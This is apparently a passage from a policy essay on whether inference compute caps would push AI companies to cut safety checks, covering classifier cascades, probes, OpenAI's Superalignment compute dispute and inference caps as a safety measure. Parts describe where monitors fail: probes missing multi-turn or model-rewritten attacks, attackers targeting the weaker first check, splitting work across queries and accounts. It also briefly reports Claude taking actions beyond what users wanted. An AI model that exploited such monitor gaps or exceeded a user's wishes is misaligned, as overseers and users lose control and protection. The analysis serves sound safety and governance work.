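If the answer needs 5 units, the 2-unit check brings the total to 7, which is under the cap of 10, so the company has no reason to drop the check. If the answer needs 8, the total just fits. But if the answer needs 30, the company can give it 8 units with the check or 10 without. Dropping the check then gives the answer 25 percent more computing, whereas without a cap the check would have added less than 7 percent to the computing for this query.

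The company's incentive to drop the check grows quickly as the cap tightens. If k is 1, the loss under a cap of 10 is 1/8 with the check and 1/10 without it, so the company gains 0.025 by dropping the check. Under a cap of 4, the loss is 1/2 with the check and 1/4 without it, so the gain is 0.25, ten times as much. The company keeps the check only if its own share of the harm the check prevents is greater than this gain.

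A monitor is less likely to be cut if the computing it uses is proportional to the answer's. If it adds 10 percent to the answer's computing, the answer gets 9.1 units under a cap of 10 and 3.6 under a cap of 4. Dropping the monitor gives the answer 10 percent more computing in either case. A per-query cap therefore most threatens checks that use a fixed amount of computing, and mainly on long and difficult tasks, since an ordinary chat might never reach the cap.

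A company under a yearly compute limit can keep its answers and safety checks as they are by serving fewer queries. That doesn't work under a per-query cap, because turning one user away doesn't increase the compute allowed for another user's query.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

There is no legal limit on inference to study, so the closest evidence is what companies have done when computing was scarce for commercial reasons. The best-known case concerns research, not inference.

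In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that, over four years, it would devote to this problem 20 percent of the computing power it had obtained by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the OpenAI safety team led by Jan Leike and company cofounder Ilya Sutskever never got anything close to the promised 20 percent, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more in between, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. After resigning, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat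 to shiny products".

Nobody had made clear what the 20 percent meant. One of Kahn's sources said it could have been 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the computing in the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment but has since said it continues to uphold the commitment. Its original announcement said it expected many teams to contribute, so the computing that one team received doesn't show whether the company kept its promise.

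The episode fits the argument fairly well. No customer was paying for the safety work, and it lost out even though the company had publicly promised to support it. But scarcity may not have been the only reason. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's computing problems got worse after that, and sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems went back to the beginning.

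Research is also easier to put off than a check on a live service. OpenAI could delay an alignment experiment by six months without immediate harm to users, but if it switched off a classifier, someone might soon get hurt and the company might have to defend the decision in court.

### What companies cut in 2025 and 2026

More recent cuts did involve inference, and the clearest ones reduced the compute spent on answers. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort also helped customers stay within their usage limits, and in Anthropic's own tests the model was only slightly less intelligent.

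Customers soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or diverting computing to its next model, Mythos. The company denied that computing constraints were a factor, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for its Teams and Enterprise customers.

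OpenAI made similar cuts, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. On January 10, 2026, it lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for its model GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3. The January change also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, which OpenAI restored on February 4.

A month earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had stopped automatically sending difficult questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model, though they could still select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described it as a way to save money, since many people would probably never change the setting. OpenAI can also switch paying users to a smaller model when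 they reach their limits, as it began to do with GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026.

These cases count against the idea that safety checks are always cut first. The companies cut reasoning that improves the answers customers pay for. But less reasoning can also mean less safety, because reasoning helps OpenAI's models follow its policies. A free user whose question no longer goes to a reasoning model loses some of that protection, even though nobody decided to cut a safety check.

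When Claude Code's answers got worse, customers complained, and Anthropic restored the old setting in just under five weeks. If it had run one of its classifiers on fewer conversations instead, customers would have had nothing to complain about. So the absence of reports about such cuts is only weak evidence that companies haven't made them.

### Distress conversations and selective checking

The closest thing to a documented cut in safety inference concerns users in distress. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This meant using more computing on an answer specifically to make it safer. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying on September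 28 that OpenAI had begun testing the system.

Five days later, OpenAI began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of GPT-5 Thinking if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning, so that help would arrive more quickly. Instant is faster and doesn't do the same long reasoning, but OpenAI had updated it and said it now handled these conversations just as well as Thinking.

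If Instant was as good, OpenAI had found a way to provide the same safety with less computing, as companies have done with classifiers. If it wasn't, OpenAI had cut a safety measure about a month after announcing it. In the release notes, OpenAI says that mental health experts guided the update, but it gives no test results, so outsiders can't easily tell which happened. A legal limit on computing would probably lead to many more changes like this one, and regulators would have the same difficulty judging each of them.

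Companies also ration checks by choosing which conversations to examine closely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning, the kind of close review that GPT-6 Astra's riskier conversations get, took as much as 16 percent of total computing in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, the reasoning added as much as about 19 percent to the computing used for everything else.

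OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of checking is hard to scale to everything on a platform, so it relies on cascades. It also sometimes sends the answer before the check finishes. When it releases a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relatively heavy computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

A company under a computing limit could easily go further by raising the threshold at which the first classifier in a cascade passes a conversation on. The more compute-intensive check would remain in place but run on fewer conversations, and the company could still truthfully say that it had the same safeguards as before. But OpenAI's description doesn't show that it has cut coverage in this way, and its monitoring of tool use in GPT-6 Astra expanded coverage.

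### Lawsuits, reputation and law

Those who expect checks to survive can reply that λ can rise. If courts make a company pay for the harm its models do, or customers leave after a scandal, the company bears more of the harm and has more reason to prevent it. In the illustration, s* depends only on the ratio of λ to p, so if λ and the price of computing both double, the company doesn't cut its safety computing.

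Public pressure does seem to have this effect. OpenAI's plan to use reasoning models for people in distress came after growing criticism of how ChatGPT handled mental health emergencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the company also faced several lawsuits and complaints that it rushed out models despite safety risks. OpenAI denied rushing its latest release.

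Some checks protect the customer directly. A business that lets an AI agent work on its servers wants a check that stops the agent from deleting the wrong files. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless the cars are capable and safe. When safety is part of the product, a company short of computing power has no special reason to cut those checks first.

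The argument is more convincing for checks that protect outsiders from the customer, such as those for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI already screens every conversation with GPT-6 Astra for these subjects, so it evidently has strong reasons to pay for these checks. It may fear the reaction to a single disaster, or expect strict laws if it doesn't act. Its employees may also simply care about preventing a disaster, which has the same effect on the company's choices as a higher λ.

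Liability is limited, though, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If it is worth $500 billion and its model contributes to $5 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the harm, however strict the courts are. Lawsuits also work best when there is an identifiable victim and a saved conversation, as there may be when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress. They work less well when an attacker combines answers from several companies' models, because no single company can expect to bear much of the blame. For harms like these, a legal minimum for safety checks would apply regardless of how much of the damage the company expected to pay for.

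## The case that safety checks are cheap enough to survive

Between early 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic reduced the computing that one important kind of safety check adds to every answer from about 24 percent to about 1 percent. A company that has to cut back can free a lot of computing by switching off a check that adds 24 percent, but switching off one that adds 1 percent frees almost nothing and risks a disaster. Progress like this is the main reason to think that safety checks would survive a limit on inference.

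### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are refusal classifiers trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of rules, called a constitution, and uses Claude to generate training examples from it. For instance, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

Anthropic tested the 2025 version of its classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model do something it would normally refuse. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86 percent of them worked on an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4 percent worked when one classifier read the prompts and another read the answers. Adding the classifiers increased compute by 23.7 percent. The refusal rate for harmless requests also rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically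 significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic then gave the public a week to break the system and offered cash prizes. The 339 participants who got past at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the week. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all eight.

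*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this version's successor, reports that the extra computing and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of this version. No law limited Anthropic's computing at the time, so these drawbacks were enough on their own to hold back an effective safety check. That supports the pessimists' view of how companies behave, but the drawbacks also gave Anthropic a reason to make the check cheaper.

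Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor, published in January 2026, adds only about 1 percent to compute. During a month of scoring live traffic in the background, it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. In over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The table shows the four designs Anthropic compared. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

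| Design | Computing used by the checks (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the first design adds 23.7 percent to the computing, the last adds 0.8 percent, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. But that figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the month-long trial was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet probably takes less computing to run, in which case the same classifier would add a larger percentage.

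It is less certain that the last design is also more secure. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which would be worse than the first design's. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

### How the cost fell

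Anthropic made three changes. The first addressed attacks that made the prompt and the answer each look harmless to a classifier that checked only one of them. Anthropic switched to a single classifier that checks both together while the model is still generating the answer. This cut the rate of serious weaknesses by about half but took 50 percent more computing, because a larger model now had to check the answers.

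The second change was a cascade. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

cost = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 is the cost of the second, and f is the share of traffic that the first check passes on. Anthropic's first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10 percent of the traffic. If we set c2 to 1, the cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

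so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second classifier on everything. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline saved more computing, and the complete system used 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced.

A cascade can use a small, imprecise model for the first check because the second check usually clears harmless requests that the first wrongly flags, so the customer still gets an answer.

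The first check in this cascade still accounted for 77 percent of the computing (0.33 out of 0.43), so the third change was to replace it with a probe. The probe multiplies numbers the main model has already produced by weights set in training, adds up the results and converts the total into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. It averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that even a small separate classifier needs about 21,000 times as much computing per token as a probe.

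The probe makes c1 almost zero, and it passed on 5.5 percent of the traffic, so the cost is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

or about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports. When an exchange reaches the second check, the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. In Anthropic's tests, combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone, because they tend to make different mistakes.

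### Reusing computation in other systems

Anthropic had already studied ways to reuse the main model's computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent to the cost. They then retrained a copy of a model's last layer as a classifier. The main model already runs the earlier layers, so the classifier adds only about one layer of computation. It detected requests about biological weapons slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter the size of the main model.

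A simple probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the study's compute figures are only illustrative. They are 4.25 percent of the main model's compute for the retrained layer and 0.1 percent for the probe.

Google DeepMind has found similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) estimates that using a similarly capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of a service. To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, the researchers built a probe that passes uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination scored better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. Google now uses such probes in Gemini.

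Probes also cause very little delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter model slowed down when the software saved the numbers from one layer for a probe. The slowdown was too small to measure with one request at a time and 0.067 percent with eight at once.

Not every company has reduced the computing overhead of its safety checks to 1 percent. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI accepts this overhead partly because a monitor that reasons can apply a new policy immediately, while an ordinary classifier has to be retrained. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its open-weight reasoning monitor, so the check that uses more computing isn't always better.

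Anthropic's 1 percent figure also covers only one family of harms. Ten similar cascades for ten other subjects might add 10 percent, because each probe would send its own false alarms to a second check. These savings apply to classifiers and monitors, not to debate or ensembles.

### A check that customers want

Some checks also make the product more useful. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93 percent of these requests, often without much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of checks that can replace most of these requests. Reading files and editing the user's own project need no check. For riskier actions, a model first gives a one-token verdict and reasons at length only if the verdict is to block. With this second step, the system blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions instead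 of 8.5 percent.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands, the default for most subscribers and stopped charging them for the tokens the classifier uses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

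A company short of compute would have a commercial reason to keep this check, because it lets customers leave Claude working alone for hours. The checks against weapons lack that commercial benefit, so their survival depends more on how little compute they use.

### Spending heavily on a few dangerous tasks

If ordinary checks are cheap, a company might also afford some very expensive ones. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, proposes using expensive checks only on the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, less than 1 percent of the total. The essay argues that the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that a company that pays for them will lose to competitors that don't, assumes the company pays for them on every task.

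Suppose a share p of a company's computing goes to tasks that get special treatment, and the treatment multiplies their cost by m. The company's total cost is then multiplied by

1 + p(m − 1).

In the essay's example, 0.1 percent of actions become 100 times as expensive. If they are of average length, the total rises by about 10 percent. The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of computing that gets the treatment | Total cost if it is 10 times as expensive | Total cost if it is 100 times as expensive |
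|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.9% | +9.9% |
| 1% | +9% | +99% |
| 5% | +45% | +495% |

The added cost depends on critical tasks' share of computing, which may be much larger than their share of all tasks. The essay's examples of critical work include developing leading AI models and moving a major company's database, which are long jobs. If 0.1 percent of tasks are critical and each uses ten times as much computing as the average task, they take up about 1 percent of the computing. Making them 100 times as expensive would then roughly double the company's total cost.

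The company also has to know which tasks are dangerous. The essay suggests starting with the obvious ones and designing work so that the critical steps happen in one place, much as companies give only a few employees access to the bank account. It concedes that the plan would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but considers this unlikely. The plan seems more promising for preventing accidents by AI agents than for stopping misuse. A company usually knows when an agent is working on its main database, but someone planning an attack will try to make each request look ordinary.

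### Averages and per-query caps

A yearly limit lets a company use a lot of computing on a few queries, but a per-query cap might not. Suppose a company answers 1,000 queries in a year. One is dangerous and needs 100 units of computing with all its safety checks, and the others need 1 unit each. The total is 1,099 units, so a yearly limit of 1,100 would cover everything. A cap of 2 units per query would allow up to 2,000 units in total, but the dangerous query could use only 2 of the 100 units it needs.

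If the regulator raised the cap to 100 units, every ordinary query could also use 100 times as much computing as it does now, so the cap would restrain almost nothing.

A cap would constrain Anthropic's cascade much less. If the cascade adds 1 percent to computing on average and 5.5 percent of exchanges reach the second check, that check adds about 18 percent to the computing for each of those exchanges, assuming they are of average length. An answer and its check would together fit under the cap as long as the answer used no more than about 85 percent of it.

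Above that level, the check is the part most likely to be lost, because it finishes after the answer. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of AI agents that overran their spending limits, compares ways for software to enforce a budget. Some programs add up the cost after each model call, so one call can still go over the limit. A stricter design estimates the cost beforehand and blocks any call that would exceed the budget. If an answer had already used 90 percent of its cap, this design would block the 18 percent check.

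The company could reserve compute for the second check, but it would have to do so for every query because it doesn't know in advance which answers will need the check. With the 18 percent check, answers could use up to 85 percent of the cap. If the second monitor were as large as the main model and read everything, answers could use only about half. If the special treatment made a query use 100 times as much compute, answers could use only 1 percent.

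A company that couldn't run the second check would still have to do something with the requests that the first one flagged:

- It could refuse them all. Anthropic's cascade would then refuse 5.5 percent of requests instead of 0.05 percent, and Claude Code would block 8.5 percent of harmless actions instead of 0.4 percent.
- It could answer them all, which would make the first check pointless.
- It could let the probe decide alone, with a stricter threshold for blocking. In Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks, a probe did almost as well as the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.
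- It could pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic already does this with Claude Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that this doesn't happen at all in more than 95 percent of sessions.

The last two options need little or no extra computing, so a per-query cap would probably make this kind of protection less accurate but not end it. The cap would do much more damage to the 100-fold treatment, which has no low-compute substitute.

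### What cheap checks miss

Cheap checks are weakest against determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues tested their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on several kinds of cyberattack request:

| Kind of request | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Inside a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Disguised with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
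| Built up over several messages | 26% | 14% |
| Rewritten by another model to avoid detection | 42% | 21% |

The probe did at least as well as Flash on the first three kinds, but it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash on the others. The researchers' overall score partly understates this gap because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An older, simpler type of probe missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts, so a probe can fail almost completely on a kind of input missing from its training.

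In a cascade, whatever the first check misses never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could exploit this by concentrating on the weaker model, but they hadn't tested their own classifiers against people trying to beat them. When Anthropic tested its two-stage cascade, experts outside the prize program did find universal jailbreaks, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools.

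The second check can also let dangerous actions through. In a small test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, Claude Code's first check missed 6.6 percent. The full cascade missed 17 percent, because the second check's longer reasoning wrongly cleared some actions that the first had flagged.

Attackers have also got past the classifiers on released models. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted U.S. export controls in 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledges that future attackers may be more skilled than the people who enter prize competitions. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had met its goal of building an automated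 system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its prize hunters combined.

Some misuse is hard to detect from a single exchange. If criminals steal a business customer's login, each request may look normal, and the theft shows up only as an unusual pattern of traffic, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Checking whole conversations can take far more computing than checking each message on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's compute use from the tokens it reads and writes each time it runs. In a conversation of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 50,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads about 2.5 million.

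Reusing the main model's computation can avoid most of this rereading. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its own replies. The service has already stored Claude's computation on the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few more tokens. The system flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Because the assessment follows the reply, it can help Anthropic find an attacker but can't stop that reply.

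Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for the person or more expensive model that has to review flagged conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the system would correctly flag about 78 out of a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. The false-alarm rate can also be higher than planned. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor designed to keep false alarms below 10 percent had a rate of 18.7 percent on new data. In a cascade that starts with a probe, nearly doubling the flagged requests nearly doubles the compute needed.

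A check protects only the traffic it runs on, however little compute it uses. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A compute shortage could create smaller gaps without anyone deciding to cut monitoring. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic. By default, a monitoring probe that falls behind loses data instead of slowing down the answer, so some monitoring could disappear when servers are overloaded.

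## The case that limiting inference is itself a safety measure

A limit on inference could leave a model too weak to carry out a dangerous request at all, whereas a monitor makes the request less likely to succeed. People who favor limits for this reason think the limits could reduce danger overall, even if companies cut some safety checks to stay within them.

### What extra inference adds

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives an early example in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Adding the search raised the rating to 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

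Language models now show a similar gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the limit for the best models was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results in simulated attacks on whole networks by up to 59 percent, and that the operator needed no particular technical skill.

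Other kinds of task respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual:

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
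| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. A cap would therefore weaken a hacking agent much more than a medical chatbot. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap would hold back each new generation more than the last.

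### Why rules on training miss this

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A U.S. executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither rule covers inference.

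Ord argues that a developer can stay below such a threshold and make up the difference with inference. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

effective training computing = training computing × (increase in inference)^0.7

Under the rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The research behind the rule supports exponents from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

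OpenAI had already shown its model o3 using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord thought someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks, but warned that many techniques stopped helping well before that. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, over a million times the 750 tokens in Bornstein and Bedi's typical query. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a response to Ord from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more modest figure for early reasoning models, which on some benchmarks matched ordinary models trained with 10 times as much computing.

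Adding inference to the training total wouldn't fix the rules. A query that uses ten thousand times the typical compute takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 used for training. The total would hardly change, even though the model performed like one with hundreds of times as much training. Counting every user's queries would change the total, but the total would then mostly measure how popular the model was.

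Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers requiring cloud companies to report unusually large uses of inference. He concedes that this would be more intrusive, and that dangerous abilities might not need unusual amounts of computing. Ord doesn't propose a cap on inference, but he sees a similar difficulty in moving from training thresholds to rules on inference, which have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models.

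### Aguirre's case for a speed limit

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard caps on running AI as well as training it, to stop it from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". His greatest fear is a runaway, in which AI systems that can do AI research as well as people could improve themselves. He thinks superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people. The cap on training limits how capable each model can become, while the cap on running speed limits how much work a system of connected models can do in a given time. Aguirre expects the two together to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

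Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would not constrain today's hacking agents. A model with 500 billion active parameters could process 100 million tokens a second under it, so one of AISI's 50-million-token runs would use half a second's allowance. Aguirre acknowledges that, unless the cap is quite low, it probably won't stop AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption.

He therefore wants other safeguards too. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* proposes that governments ban anything above the caps. Developers of the most capable systems below the caps would have to show that those systems were controllable, resisted malicious use and had a kill switch that nobody could remove.

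Aguirre also thinks limits could encourage safer designs. If developers can't rely on one enormous model, it becomes more practical to combine smaller components in ways people can monitor and understand. Checks between the components would use inference, but the limit would be high enough to leave plenty of room for them.

### Weighing danger against protection

A much lower cap could affect both the danger and the checks. We can write the expected harm as

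harm = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success.

If a cap led a company to drop classifiers as effective as Anthropic's were in its 2025 test, about 20 times as many attempts would succeed. The cap would then have to reduce the average damage from each successful attempt by about 95 percent to keep total damage from rising.

Limiting inference might itself be a safety measure against long cyberattacks. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million tokens per task would stop current models from completing that attack, if people couldn't evade the cap.

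A per-query compute cap probably wouldn't block dangerous weapons information. A dangerous answer about a pathogen might take only a few hundred tokens, so a cap that allowed ordinary answers would allow that one too. A company that dropped its classifiers to save computing would lose protection without making the answer any less dangerous. In terms of the model by Jensen and colleagues, better performance may make safety much harder to achieve for long cyberattacks but not for short answers.

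But a cap at this level would give companies little reason to drop their checks. It would allow over 3,000 times as many tokens as Bornstein and Bedi's typical query, so even the most compute-intensive checks described so far would fit easily under the cap in an ordinary chat. They would leave less compute for the answer only on very long tasks.

Suppose a monitor adds 10 percent to the computing and shares the cap with a hacking agent. The agent can then use about 2.3 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If the length of the longest task it can do rises smoothly between AISI's two measurements, that length falls from 2 hours to about 1 hour and 53 minutes. Dropping the monitor would therefore restore only about 7 minutes of the agent's reach, compared with the 12 hours that the cap removes.

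A weaker model may also need fewer checks. Anthropic already relies on this when it passes flagged requests to a less capable model.

### Splitting a task into many queries

These benefits depend on capping compute for the whole task. A cap on each query is easy to get around, because agents work in many small steps. McFadyen and colleagues allowed their six models 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, but whole runs could use 5 million to 30 million tokens. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary and the model carried on. An agent could work the same way under a legal cap of 16,000 tokens per query.

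Attempts that share nothing are less useful. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But if the task is too long for any single attempt, more attempts don't help. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the model's earlier actions change what it works on next, as they usually do in hacking.

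Aguirre's way of counting would catch much of this. For each output, it counts every computation that could have changed it, including work by other models. A hundred small queries that feed into one answer would count together. A classifier that can block the answer would also count, but a review after the answer has gone out would not. But the count stops where a person makes a significant change to the input, so someone could reset it by reworking each piece by hand.

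A provider also can't easily add up one person's queries across accounts it doesn't know are linked. Ansari lists the rate limits that AI companies already use, including one of 30,000 input tokens a minute for Anthropic's lowest tier of business customers. At that rate, 50 million input tokens would take 28 hours, but someone with ten accounts could finish in under three hours.

Splitting work across queries can also make safety checks less effective. Google DeepMind's probe missed a much larger share of cyberattack requests when users built them up over several messages. If a per-query cap led ordinary users to split their work too, attackers who did so would be harder to spot.

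A company could also shift computation from answering to training by letting one model reason at length, then training another to give the same answers directly. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way, which helps explain how it could play at a professional level without search. A cap on customers' queries would not cover this computation, though Aguirre's method would count it as training.

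### Models that anyone can run

A limit on AI companies doesn't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. Neither do the companies' monitors and classifiers, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. A user who switched to such a model to avoid the limit could therefore escape the safety checks too.

Ord expected inference scaling to make open-weight models less dangerous, because users would have to pay for the computing themselves. He later softened this claim to "somewhat" less important in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The cost is now a weak barrier. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run at advertised prices cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

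Open-weight models also aren't far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap may have been wider for the newest models, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, significantly below the most recent leaders.

A low cap could put closed models behind open ones. Cutting a model's limit from 14 hours to 2 means halving it 2.8 times. In AISI's tests with 2.5 million tokens, the limit for the best models doubled every 4.7 months, so the cap would undo about 13 months of progress. Recent growth has been faster with 50 million tokens, which would make the loss closer to 8 months. Both are longer than GLM-5.2's lag. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, the best hacking agents would be open models that nobody monitors.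 Defenders would also lose some of the head start that AISI says they get from using closed models first.

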